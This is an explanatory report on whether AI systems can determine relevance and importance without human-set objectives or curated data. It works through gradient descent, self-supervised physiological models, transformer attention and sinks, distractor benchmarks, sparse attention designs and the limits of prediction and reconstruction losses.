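# Whether AI systems can determine relevance and importance without human-specified objectives or curated data

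## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Every trained AI system gives some inputs more weight than others. A program that sorts photographs by person relies on the face and largely ignores the wallpaper. People sometimes supply this ranking by stating a goal or choosing the training examples, but it sometimes emerges from training without anyone having written it down. Philosophers, and later machine learning researchers, have asked how much of this ranking could arise without human goals or human selection of the data.

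Relevance is how much something bears on a given goal, question or prediction. Importance is how much something matters compared with other things, and it also covers which goals deserve pursuit. For example, a flicker on a screen can be highly relevant to whether a cable has come loose, even if that question is unimportant.

### Three abilities

Hospital monitoring illustrates the difference. A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, and nurses respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, classes an alarm as clinically actionable if it calls for an intervention within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration.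 *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms met that description. Suppose a hospital installs a system that reads all the monitors and passes on only what the nurses need to know. The system needs one of three quite different abilities, depending on what the hospital supplies.

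**Weighing inputs under a given objective.** The hospital may supply a question together with examples of right answers. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, for example, uses 1,250 alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms, which experts marked as true or false under fixed definitions. They defined asystole as at least four seconds without the spike that a heartbeat leaves on an electrocardiogram. The experts had already decided that true alarms were worth separating from false ones, and a system trained on these examples has to find which parts of the recording separate them.

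**Ranking information when no task is given.** The hospital may instead hand over months of recordings without setting a task or saying what they are for. The system would have to treat some of the content, such as a slow fall in blood pressure, as more worth keeping than the rest, such as the jolt when a patient turns over. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter on a ward, a difficulty related to what philosophers call the frame problem.

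**Choosing the objective.** Finally, the hospital could leave the purpose open. A ward can watch for cardiac arrest, pain, falls from bed or bad sleep, and every report takes some of a nurse's attention, so someone has to decide how to weigh these against one another and against that attention. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* describes the scoring rule that the organisers of a 2022 competition on detecting heart murmurs chose. They gave a weight of five to patients with a murmur, three to "unknown" and one to patients without, because a missed murmur could have serious consequences. A system that chose its own objective would have to arrive at weights like these, or at a different question altogether, by itself.

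### How training produces a ranking

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest networks, weights "express the relative importance of inputs to the final output", as Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) write in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*. In a network with many layers, a single weight rarely has such a clear meaning, but training sets it in the same way.

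Training needs an objective, the number that it drives up or down. An objective to be minimised is a loss, and it usually measures how far the network's prediction lies from a target. The standard procedure, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, describe it, takes a few examples, computes the outputs and the errors, computes the average gradient and adjusts the weights, then repeats this with many small sets of examples until the average loss stops falling. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Every weight then moves a small step against its slope:

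new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η is the step size.

A toy monitor with two inputs shows how this changes a ranking. Its alarm score is *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*m*, where *p* is the fall in blood pressure, *m* is the patient's movement, and both weights start at 0.5. In one recording *p* is 0.2 and *m* is 1, and an expert has marked the alarm as false, so the target is 0. The score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The squared-error loss is therefore 0.36, and its slopes are 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 for the pressure weight and 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 for the movement weight. A step with η = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.476 and 0.38. Movement now has a lower weight than blood pressure, although nobody wrote a rule ranking them.

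Now suppose the hospital is worried about patients falling out of bed and gives the same recording a target of 1. The prediction is still 0.6, but the slopes become −0.16 and −0.8. The same step changes the weights to 0.516 and 0.58, so movement has the larger weight. The target determined whether the weights rose or fell, even though the training procedure calculated them in both cases.

### Training without labels

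In the toy case an expert wrote the target, but self-supervised learning computes it from the data, without human labels. Each self-supervised method is defined by its pretext task, which *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) describes as a process for generating stand-in labels plus an objective to guide the learning. In some pretext tasks, training hides a word in a text or a patch of an image and scores the network on how well it fills the gap. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes both of these, and another in which two altered copies of one image should produce similar outputs.

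*A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents CARMEN, a network similar to the imagined ward system. CARMEN learned from ten kinds of waveform recorded in operating rooms and intensive care units, including the electrocardiogram, arterial pressure and airway flow. The training hides 40% of the signal, normally in blocks of 6 to 16 seconds, and the network reconstructs the missing stretches. It also predicts the next six seconds from what came before. In a later phase, it reconstructs a hidden stretch of one signal from another recorded at the same time. The recordings supply the correct answers, so doctors don't have to label the data.

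Prediction is still a goal, however, and it makes a piece of the recording relevant to the extent that it helps fill the gap. Much of the dispute over self-supervised learning is about the separate question of whether the pieces that help fill gaps are also the ones that matter to a patient.

Training produces a way of turning inputs into representations. A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input and that later steps use. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, write it as **h** = *f*(**x**), where **x** is the raw observation and *f*, the encoder, is the part of the network that converts it. In the main version of CARMEN, each quarter-second of signal becomes 768 numbers. After training, the ranking of information consists of what the representation keeps and how easily a later step can extract it.

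To find out, researchers use a downstream task, which people choose after training, either to test the representation or to use it. A common test is the linear probe, in which researchers freeze the encoder and train a single simple layer on labelled examples to predict, for instance, a coming fall in blood pressure. If the probe does well with few labels, the representation holds that information in an accessible form. Lee and colleagues ran 19 downstream tasks, from detecting sleep apnoea to estimating a patient's age.

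Zhao and Ting argue that no single number can measure how good a representation is, because that depends on the task. They define a nuisance as a factor that a representation should ignore for one task, even if it matters for another. In the toy monitor example, patient movement was a nuisance until the hospital began to worry about falls.

### Where people's choices enter

This report distinguishes five places where human influence can enter the ranking of information, rather than attributing all of it to "the data". CARMEN has examples of all five. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) makes a similar distinction for harm. It divides the sources of harm into six categories because "biased data" had come to cover too many issues to help anyone fix them.

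*How inputs are encoded.* Before a network can weigh a signal, someone decides what form the signal takes. Standard practice rescales each recording to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that signals with large values don't dominate the others. This can also make two blood pressure waves of the same shape indistinguishable, even if one patient's mean pressure is 55 mmHg and the other's is 85, on opposite sides of the 65 mmHg threshold clinicians use for intervening. Lee and colleagues therefore fed the mean and standard deviation back into every layer, except for two signals whose scale may reflect the device more than the patient. They also cut each signal into quarter-second pieces, so that one heartbeat spans about four of them.

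A network's architecture, the pattern of its connections, determines which inputs can affect one another. CARMEN uses attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs its inputs against each other. Its designers first restricted attention to one signal at a time, later allowed it across signals from the same patient, and always blocked it between patients. Architecture is one source of inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make some patterns easier to learn than others. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) lists further sources: the starting weights, penalty terms in the loss, the optimisation procedure and the decision to stop training early. It also describes the nature of this bias as poorly understood, so designers can influence what a network learns without knowing what that influence is.

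CARMEN's loss adds up several errors with fixed multipliers of 1 for filling gaps, 0.8 for predicting what comes next, and 0.3 for reconstructing one signal from another. Within a stretch of signal, an error at the highest peak counts twice as much as an error at zero, because the designers did not want long flat baselines to dominate. Training adjusts how much each pairing of signals counts, but people chose the starting values, which were about 0.88 for pairings that physiologists already regard as linked and about 0.12 for all others.

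Curation means choosing, filtering and reweighting the examples in a dataset. CARMEN's recordings, for example, come from a single hospital in Seoul. The team added records of 725 patients who died in intensive care, so that training would cover late deterioration, and sampled the rarer signals more often than their share of the archive. Human preferences also get into data that nobody has filtered. Lao (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of an ordinary web search for pictures of cups, in which the handles often point to the right.

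Researchers often test several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best on their tasks. Lee and colleagues trained CARMEN in three sizes and made the middle one their main model because its scores were stable across all categories of task. The 19 tasks therefore influenced the choice of main representation, although none of them was used in training.

Besides these five, people also supply labels, which are the most visible human contribution. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Klopfenstein and colleagues developed rules for marking past alarms as actionable. Three doctors listed the interventions that should count for each type of alarm, and the team agreed on time windows. Checking on the patient did not count, nor did a blood transfusion, since staff do not usually give one directly after the first alarm. All of these decisions affect what a network trained on the labels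 learns.

"Without human labels" rules out only this contribution, not the other five. Even then, labels usually enter later. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) describes the usual sequence, in which a model first trains on unlabelled data and researchers then fine-tune or evaluate it on labelled data. *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (2024) looks for ways to judge a representation without labels, but it still assesses each candidate measure by how closely it tracks the accuracy of a probe trained on labels.

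One objection is that someone always has to build the sensor and pick the objective, so no system is free of human assumptions and the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mere wording. Lao agrees that the assumptions are unavoidable but concludes that they should therefore be stated, since otherwise nobody can tell why a method works or where it will fail. If every system depends on human choices, then instead of asking whether a system is free of them, it is more useful to ask how much a ranking changes when one choice changes and the others stay fixed.

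### What would count as a yes

To count as weighing inputs under a given objective, a system must learn to rely on the inputs that matter to that objective without anyone marking them, and it must do so on cases outside its training data. Experimenters can test this by altering an input. Performance should drop if the input matters to the objective and barely change if it does not. If the objective changes, the weighting should change too, as it did in the toy monitor. Meeting this standard does not show where the objective came from.

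Ranking information without a task is harder to establish, because any loss produces some ranking, so the existence of one proves little. The ranking would have to hold under changes the designers could just as easily have made, such as hiding 60% of the signal instead of 40%, or training on a different mix of hospitals. If blood pressure ranks above movement at one setting and below it at another, the order depends on the setting. The ranking would also have to be useful for tasks that played no part in building the system or choosing which version to keep. Success on heart problems alone would establish the ranking's usefulness only for heart problems. There is some reason to think stable rankings could exist, since Lao grants that certain useful regularities come from geometry, motion or physical interaction, not from human taste.

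Choosing the objective is the most demanding standard. The system must settle on a goal that no person wrote and that no outer objective picked out beforehand. An outer objective is a fixed measure used to select a learned objective. If the ward system drafts a hundred scoring rules and the hospital keeps the one that best predicts deaths, the hospital has chosen the objective, even though the system wrote the rule. The system would also need some basis for preferring one goal to another, because even a random-number generator can produce a goal that nobody thought of. That preference would have to hold steady across situations and change when relevant new information arrives. Breaking a human goal into smaller steps, or picking from a list of goals that people drew up, would show the weaker ability to find good means to an end that someone else has set.

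## How attention weighs its inputs

Attention assigns every input an explicit share, so it is a natural place to look for a ranking inside a network. Almost all large language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with layers that process each token separately. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens, so one word can influence how the model handles another only through attention.

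### One layer, step by step

Suppose a language model is given the words "The nurse checked the cable because it was" and must predict the next one. Each token enters the attention layer as a list of numbers, *x*. The layer multiplies this list by each of three tables of learned numbers to produce three lists, the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and values carry the content that the layer passes on.

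For the last token, "was", the layer compares its query with the key of every token so far. The score of token *i* is

*s*ᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

*a*ᵢ = e^*s*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*s*ⱼ

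The layer's output is the weighted sum of the values, *o* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Suppose there are only three tokens, and "nurse" scores 2, "cable" 1 and "because" 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An attention weight therefore shows how a token compares with the others present, but not whether any of them is relevant.

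A real model runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own learned tables. Designers choose the number of heads, the softmax function and the rule that usually hides later tokens from earlier ones.

### How training sets the weights

People don't write the scores or the weights. Training adjusts the tables by gradient descent, as it adjusted the two weights of the toy monitor, and a short calculation shows which way it pushes each score.

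Let *g* be the gradient of the loss at the output, with one slope for each number in *o*. Raising one attention weight *a*ⱼ by itself would change the loss at the rate *g*·*v*ⱼ. But a score cannot change one weight by itself, since the weights have to add up to 1. When *s*ᵢ rises, *a*ᵢ rises at the rate *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) and every other weight *a*ⱼ falls at the rate *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. Adding up these effects gives

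slope for *s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ *g*·*v*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *g*·*v*ⱼ = *a*ᵢ *g*·(*v*ᵢ − *o*)

Gradient descent increases a token's attention score if moving the output towards that token's value would lower the loss, and decreases the score if it would raise the loss.

In the example, let the values be 1 for "nurse", 3 for "cable" and 0 for "because", which gives an output of about 1.4. Suppose that a higher output makes the model more likely to predict "loose". If the next word in the training text is "loose", a higher output lowers the loss, so take *g* = −1. The slopes are then about 0.27 for "nurse", −0.39 for "cable" and 0.13 for "because". One step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. The weight of "cable" rises even though nobody marked it as relevant. If the next word had been "late", *g* would be +1, and the same step would have cut the weight of "cable" to 0.15.

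Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this formula for a single head and show that it creates a feedback loop. Each value also changes during training, in proportion to the weight it receives. A value that helps a particular query gains weight, which gives that query more influence over how the value changes and makes the value more helpful still. Because of the factor *a*ᵢ in the formula, training barely changes a token's weight when that weight is near zero, however useful the token might be. What a head learns to attend to can therefore depend partly on its initial state.

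*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives an equivalent formula differently and compares it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats the actions that earned more than its average reward. Here the reward is a reduction in the loss. Attention thus learns how useful each input is for reducing the loss it is given, but the formula contains no test of whether that loss is worthwhile. For most language models, the loss is the error in predicting the next token.

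### Dilution in long texts

Because the weights share a fixed total of 1, every additional token takes something from the rest. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and *n* irrelevant tokens all score 0. The relevant token's weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*)

which is about 0.60 for *n* = 100 and about 0.015 for *n* = 10,000. The relevant token still has the highest weight by far, but irrelevant tokens now make up over 98% of the mixture. To get back to 0.60, its score would have to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

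*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dispersal is unavoidable if the scores have fixed upper and lower limits, as they do in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The proof covers the weights, but the effect on the output also depends on the values. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) describes a layer whose output need not suffer, because the table that produces the values cancels out the irrelevant tokens. Their large combined weight then adds nothing to the output, and a later step can restore the output's scale.

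In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put a whole collection of documents in the input of a small language model, BlockSearch, and trained it to answer a search query with the code of the right document. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000, the largest of which was roughly a million tokens. The model picked the right document for 95.8% of queries at 500 documents and 0.2% at 10,000. Over the same range, the right document's share of one key layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the overall size of that output shrank by only about a third. The layer still passed on a strong signal, but it now came from the wrong documents.

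Besides dilution, the scores themselves deteriorated. At least one of the layer's 16 heads scored the right document highest for 33% of queries at 5,000 documents, but for only 8% at 10,000. The task also became harder, because most of the added documents closely resembled right answers. A conventional search model, which compares fixed representations and has no shared total to divide, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. This is consistent with dilution, but Gollapudi and colleagues could not inspect the model's internal weights.

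They tested the diagnosis with two fixes. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised BlockSearch's accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to roughly 17%. Passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8%. Both results are close to the conventional search model's accuracy, which suggests that much of the information about relevance was present in the scores but lost in the averaging.

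### Attention sinks

An attention head whose query matches nothing in the text still has to distribute a total weight of 1. Heads in trained language models often give most of it to the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across such tokens while trying to save memory, and named them attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error that can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, and 5.40 when it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

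The opening words of a book are hardly that informative about a passage thousands of words later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the four opening tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions to absorb attention weight, but their content mattered little. Their explanation is that training can easily use the first tokens this way because every later token can attend to them.

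Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to a marker that opens the text. They argue that this is useful, and examined a head in Gemma 7B, a smaller model from Google, that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. When there is an apostrophe, the head gives it a high weight, and the apostrophe's value is large. Otherwise the head gives its weight to the opening marker, which has the smallest value, so the head's output is close to zero and changes almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also finds that the first token has unusually small values.

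Sinks may also stop tokens from blending into one another over many layers. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a text from "greatest" to "best" and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma's representations. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. But a sink also uses up part of the fixed total of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that this is more harmful in a text of a million tokens than in one of four thousand, since each useful token's share is already smaller.

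### Whether weights show what a model relied on

Because the most heavily weighted token can be a line break that contributes nothing, attention weights don't reliably show which inputs mattered to a prediction. Researchers were debating this before anyone called such tokens "sinks". A 2019 paper, *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different weights could often lead a model to the same prediction. A reply from the same year, *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation, and that the original weights aren't meaningless just because alternatives exist.

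*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise reason for caution. It examines image networks, including DINOv2, from a family known for attention maps that trace the outlines of objects. It identifies two kinds of sink that look the same on a map of weights, because in both, many parts of the image give most of their weight to one place. Only the values show whether anything passes from that place to the rest. Some sinks have values less than a fifth of the normal size, so the head does nothing. Others have values of normal size and distribute information by adding the same content to every part of the image.

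The experiments also included interventions on the networks. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero hardly changed the final representations, while giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Removing a distributing sink's contribution did change the result. These interventions test whether the network relies on a sink's contribution, as the standard for weighing inputs requires.

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, applied this approach to relevance judgements. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a search query and a document and asked whether the document answered the query, allowing only "yes" or "no". For each of 100 queries, they used one document that people had marked as relevant and one irrelevant document that a keyword search had ranked in its top 100. The irrelevant documents therefore tended to share words with the query.

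Their method, activation patching, runs the model three times. The first run uses the relevant document and stores the internal results. The second uses the irrelevant document. The third repeats the second but replaces the output of one component, such as a single attention head, with its stored output from the first run. If this moves the model's answer towards "yes", that component carries information that affects the judgement. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the first two runs each replacement closed, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

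Replacements at the document's tokens had the most effect in the early layers, and those at the instruction's tokens had the most effect in the middle layers. From about the fifteenth of the model's 32 layers, the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer. A few heads in the middle layers compared the query with the document, but even the strongest closed only about a tenth of the gap, so no single head seems to account for the relevance judgement.

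Liu and colleagues then disabled groups of heads by replacing their outputs with an average. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of relevant documents it finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right, was 0.91 and did not change when they disabled 80 of the model's 1,024 heads at random. When they disabled the 80 heads with the largest effects, the score fell to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. The same operation removed the model's ability to improve the order of a list of search results.

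Most of that drop came from heads that act at the last token. Disabling 20 of these cut the score to 0.55, compared with 0.81 for the top 20 at the query and 0.90 for the top 20 at the document. At least one of the important late heads mainly promotes the words "yes" and "no", so part of the damage may be to the model's ability to state a judgement rather than to the judgement itself. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in two other models of about the same size, but they did not examine how the models acquired the ability to judge relevance. People also supplied the question and the standard of relevance used to score the answers.

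### Irrelevant material in the prompt

Researchers can also test selection without looking inside the model, by adding material that should not change its answer. In a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues and a 2024 test called GSM-NoOp, language models of the time solved school arithmetic problems less accurately when the problems included irrelevant statements.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a broader version on seven models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws its problems from eleven existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each problem appears alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat, and with a "hard negative", a text that another language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The team removed examples in which the added text might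 have helped, which left 2,766 for each of the four versions.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest of the seven on clean problems, averaged 77.8 without added text, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with a hard negative. Hard negatives lowered its score only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. A plausible reason is that a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas in the other test a text on the right subject looks just like evidence.

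The benchmark's most striking figure, a drop of about 80% for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, depends partly on the choice of average. Lee, Jo and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which very low scores dominate, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls by about 45%, which is still a large loss.

Models did better when irrelevant material was easier to identify. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave openly available models a four-step deduction and mixed the rules they needed with irrelevant ones. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules. gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus still solved every problem with 128, but DeepSeek-R1-14b's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. These results and those from NoisyBench suggest that the amount of irrelevant material matters less than how closely it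 resembles what the model needs.

In NoisyBench, accuracy fell as models wrote more reasoning about problems with added text. Similarly, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that, among models that answer questions about images, versions trained to reason mentioned irrelevant visual details more often than the versions they were built from, especially in wrong answers. Once a model writes a distraction into its reasoning, the distraction becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

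Lee, Jo and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to overcome the weakness. Its average score with hard negatives was 24.6 before training. Training it to imitate worked examples lowered the score to 16.7. Rewarding correct final answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4. The gain from the extra reward was modest, and that reward relied on people having already specified which information was helpful.

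### Designs that change the selection

Engineers have also changed the attention layer. In some designs, the ordinary training loss is enough for the new part to learn what to select, while in others that part needs its own training target.

**Gated attention** lets a head reduce its own output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token. The language-modelling loss trains these gates with the rest of the model. Because a head can now output almost nothing without using a sink, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The share was still 36.4% when the gate was the same for every input, so the drop depended on closing the gate for some tokens and opening it for others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports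 the same contrast in its own experiments and concludes that sinks had been serving as an improvised gate.

Removing the sinks barely improved performance on texts of the length used in training. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks that include finding items in long texts, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ordinary one 79.5. When both models were extended to 128,000 tokens by a method that needs no further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies on sinks adapts badly when its handling of positions changes, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

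**Differential attention** computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a learned multiple of one from the other, so the weight that irrelevant tokens receive in both sets tends to cancel. It is also trained with the ordinary loss. Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that with one such function, a fixed number of high-scoring tokens can keep all the weight however long the text becomes, if their scores are far enough above the rest.

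**Learned sparse attention** selects which tokens the main attention layer will process. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small additional network, the indexer, that quickly scores every earlier token. The main attention layer then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. This is meant to save computation, since comparing every token with every other takes a great deal of it in long texts.

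The ordinary loss cannot easily train a selector like this. A token is either in the top 2,048 or out, and a slight change in its score usually changes nothing, so the loss usually gives the selector no gradient to learn from. DeepSeek therefore gave the indexer a separate objective. In a warm-up phase, the main model ran full attention with its parameters frozen. Engineers summed its attention weights across all heads and trained the indexer to reproduce the resulting distribution, using a loss that measures the difference between the two. They then turned on selection and trained both parts, the indexer only to match the main attention and the main model only to predict text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar selector, which learns by matching the main attention, and a rule that always includes a local block of text.

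DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous version of its model, so an indexer that uses little compute can evidently learn most of what the full attention would have selected. But the indexer learns relevance by copying the main attention, which learned its own weights from the error in predicting text. If the main attention puts weight on a sink, the indexer learns to keep the sink. During the second phase of training, the indexer's loss covers only the tokens it has already selected, so leaving out a useful token does not directly produce a correction.

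## What prediction and reconstruction losses count as important

Attention may or may not learn to favour the inputs that matter to people, depending on the loss. The two most common losses, one for text and one for images, contain no term for importance.

### Next-token loss

For a text of *N* tokens, a language model's loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, having read only the tokens before it. With the natural logarithm, the unit of loss is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 nats, and one that gives it 0.045 loses about 3.1.

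Suppose one version of a model has a loss 3 nats higher than another on one token in 1,000 and the same loss on the rest. Its average loss is 0.003 nats higher. This difference is the same whether the token is the dose in a prescription or the word "but" where the model gave "however" a higher probability.

The gradient does not distinguish the two cases either. The model computes *p* by applying softmax to the scores for its whole vocabulary, so the slope of −ln *p* with respect to the right token's score is *p* − 1. The dose and "but" both have a probability of 0.045, so the slope is −0.955 for each. At 0.9 the slope is only −0.1, so a token that the model already predicts well has little effect on training.

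*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tracked the losses of about 320,000 tokens while training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on web pages about mathematics. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell clearly for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. Many of the tokens whose losses kept fluctuating were noise. The loss's slope is steepest where the prediction is worst, so a random serial number that no model could predict keeps affecting the weights.

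### What text prediction still teaches

The loss weights all tokens equally as targets, but tokens can differ enormously in how much they affect later predictions. Suppose a patient's notes mention a penicillin allergy in the first line. The allergy explains which antibiotic the doctor chose, why a nurse queried an order and what the discharge letter warns about. If the model's loss is 0.5 nats higher on each of 20 later tokens without this information, the total increase is 10 nats, more than three times that from the misjudged dose. Training therefore pushes the model to keep the allergy in its representation.

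This works because people wrote the notes. Doctors record a patient's blood pressure and leave out the colour of the curtains. They repeat the facts that worry them and cite them as reasons for what they do next. A model has to learn some of the writers' priorities to predict such text well, so the ranking comes from human choices expressed in ordinary writing.

Next-token prediction loss depends on what the training text includes and how often. If a patient's notes end just after a drug dose, no later token depends on the dose, and the loss weights it like any other token, however much it matters to the patient. A cookie notice that appears on millions of web pages contributes far more to the average loss than a rare side effect described in one paper.

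### Squared pixel error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. For images, the usual loss is the squared pixel error

*L* = (1/*P*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

where *P* is the number of pixels, *x*ⱼ is a pixel's true brightness and *x̂*ⱼ is its brightness in the reconstruction.

In a simple ball game on an 84×84-pixel screen, a 2×2 ball covers 4 of 7,056 pixels. If the ball is white (1) on black (0) and the network leaves it out, the mean squared error is 4/7,056, or about 0.0006. The error is about the same if the network makes the whole screen 0.024 too bright. A player would barely notice the extra brightness but could not play without the ball.

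The allergy affects later tokens, but the ball has no comparable effect, because a network that reconstructs one frame at a time never has to predict where the ball goes next. A camera also records everything in front of it, so people select less of what appears in a picture than of what appears in a text.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran into this problem when they trained agents to play two video games. An autoencoder compressed each frame, a second network predicted how the compressed frames would change, and only a small controller had access to the reward. In the racing game, the autoencoder reduced each frame to 32 numbers, and the controller had 867 weights. The agent earned points for driving over road tiles and averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

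The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that the autoencoder reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of a Doom level, which was irrelevant to the task of dodging fireballs, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in the racing game. The agent solved the racing game anyway. The paper suggests training the autoencoder together with a network that predicts rewards, but notes that the autoencoder might then need retraining for every new task.

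Later video networks also lose small objects. *IntPhys 2* (2025) shows a ball fading from the reconstructions of the video model Cosmos while it is still visible in the original, though the paper offers the ball's small size only as a speculative explanation. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested whether VideoMAE, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of video, still represented balls of different sizes after they had gone out of sight. For a 32-pixel ball in a 224×224 frame, the estimated probability that the ball was present fell from 1.00 to zero within about 0.3 seconds. For a 16-pixel ball it started at 0.40, and for smaller balls it was zero throughout.

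Pixel error cannot be the whole explanation, because the released version of V-JEPA 2, which predicts representations instead of pixels, also lost the ball. With masks that covered only part of the clip's duration, the estimate was still 0.80 at the last of six time steps. The designers' choice of what to mask made a large difference even without a pixel loss.

### Why reconstruction favours the wrong details

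Squared error gives priority to whatever varies most from image to image. Suppose photographs of cats differ in only two independent ways, overall brightness with a variance of 9 and ear shape with a variance of 1, and an autoencoder can keep just one number. Keeping brightness leaves an average squared error of 1, while keeping ear shape leaves 9. Minimizing the loss therefore means keeping brightness, even if only ear shape distinguishes the breeds.

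In real photographs, the directions of variation are patterns across all the pixels. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance, and the best linear autoencoder that stores *K* numbers per image keeps the top *K*. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether those top directions are also the ones needed to recognise objects.

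One experiment used filtered copies of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. One copy kept only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and another kept only the bottom directions, which account for 20%. The two sets of directions overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. A classifier trained and tested on the first copy reached 45% accuracy, while one trained and tested on the second reached 55%, even though the second copy kept much less of the variance.

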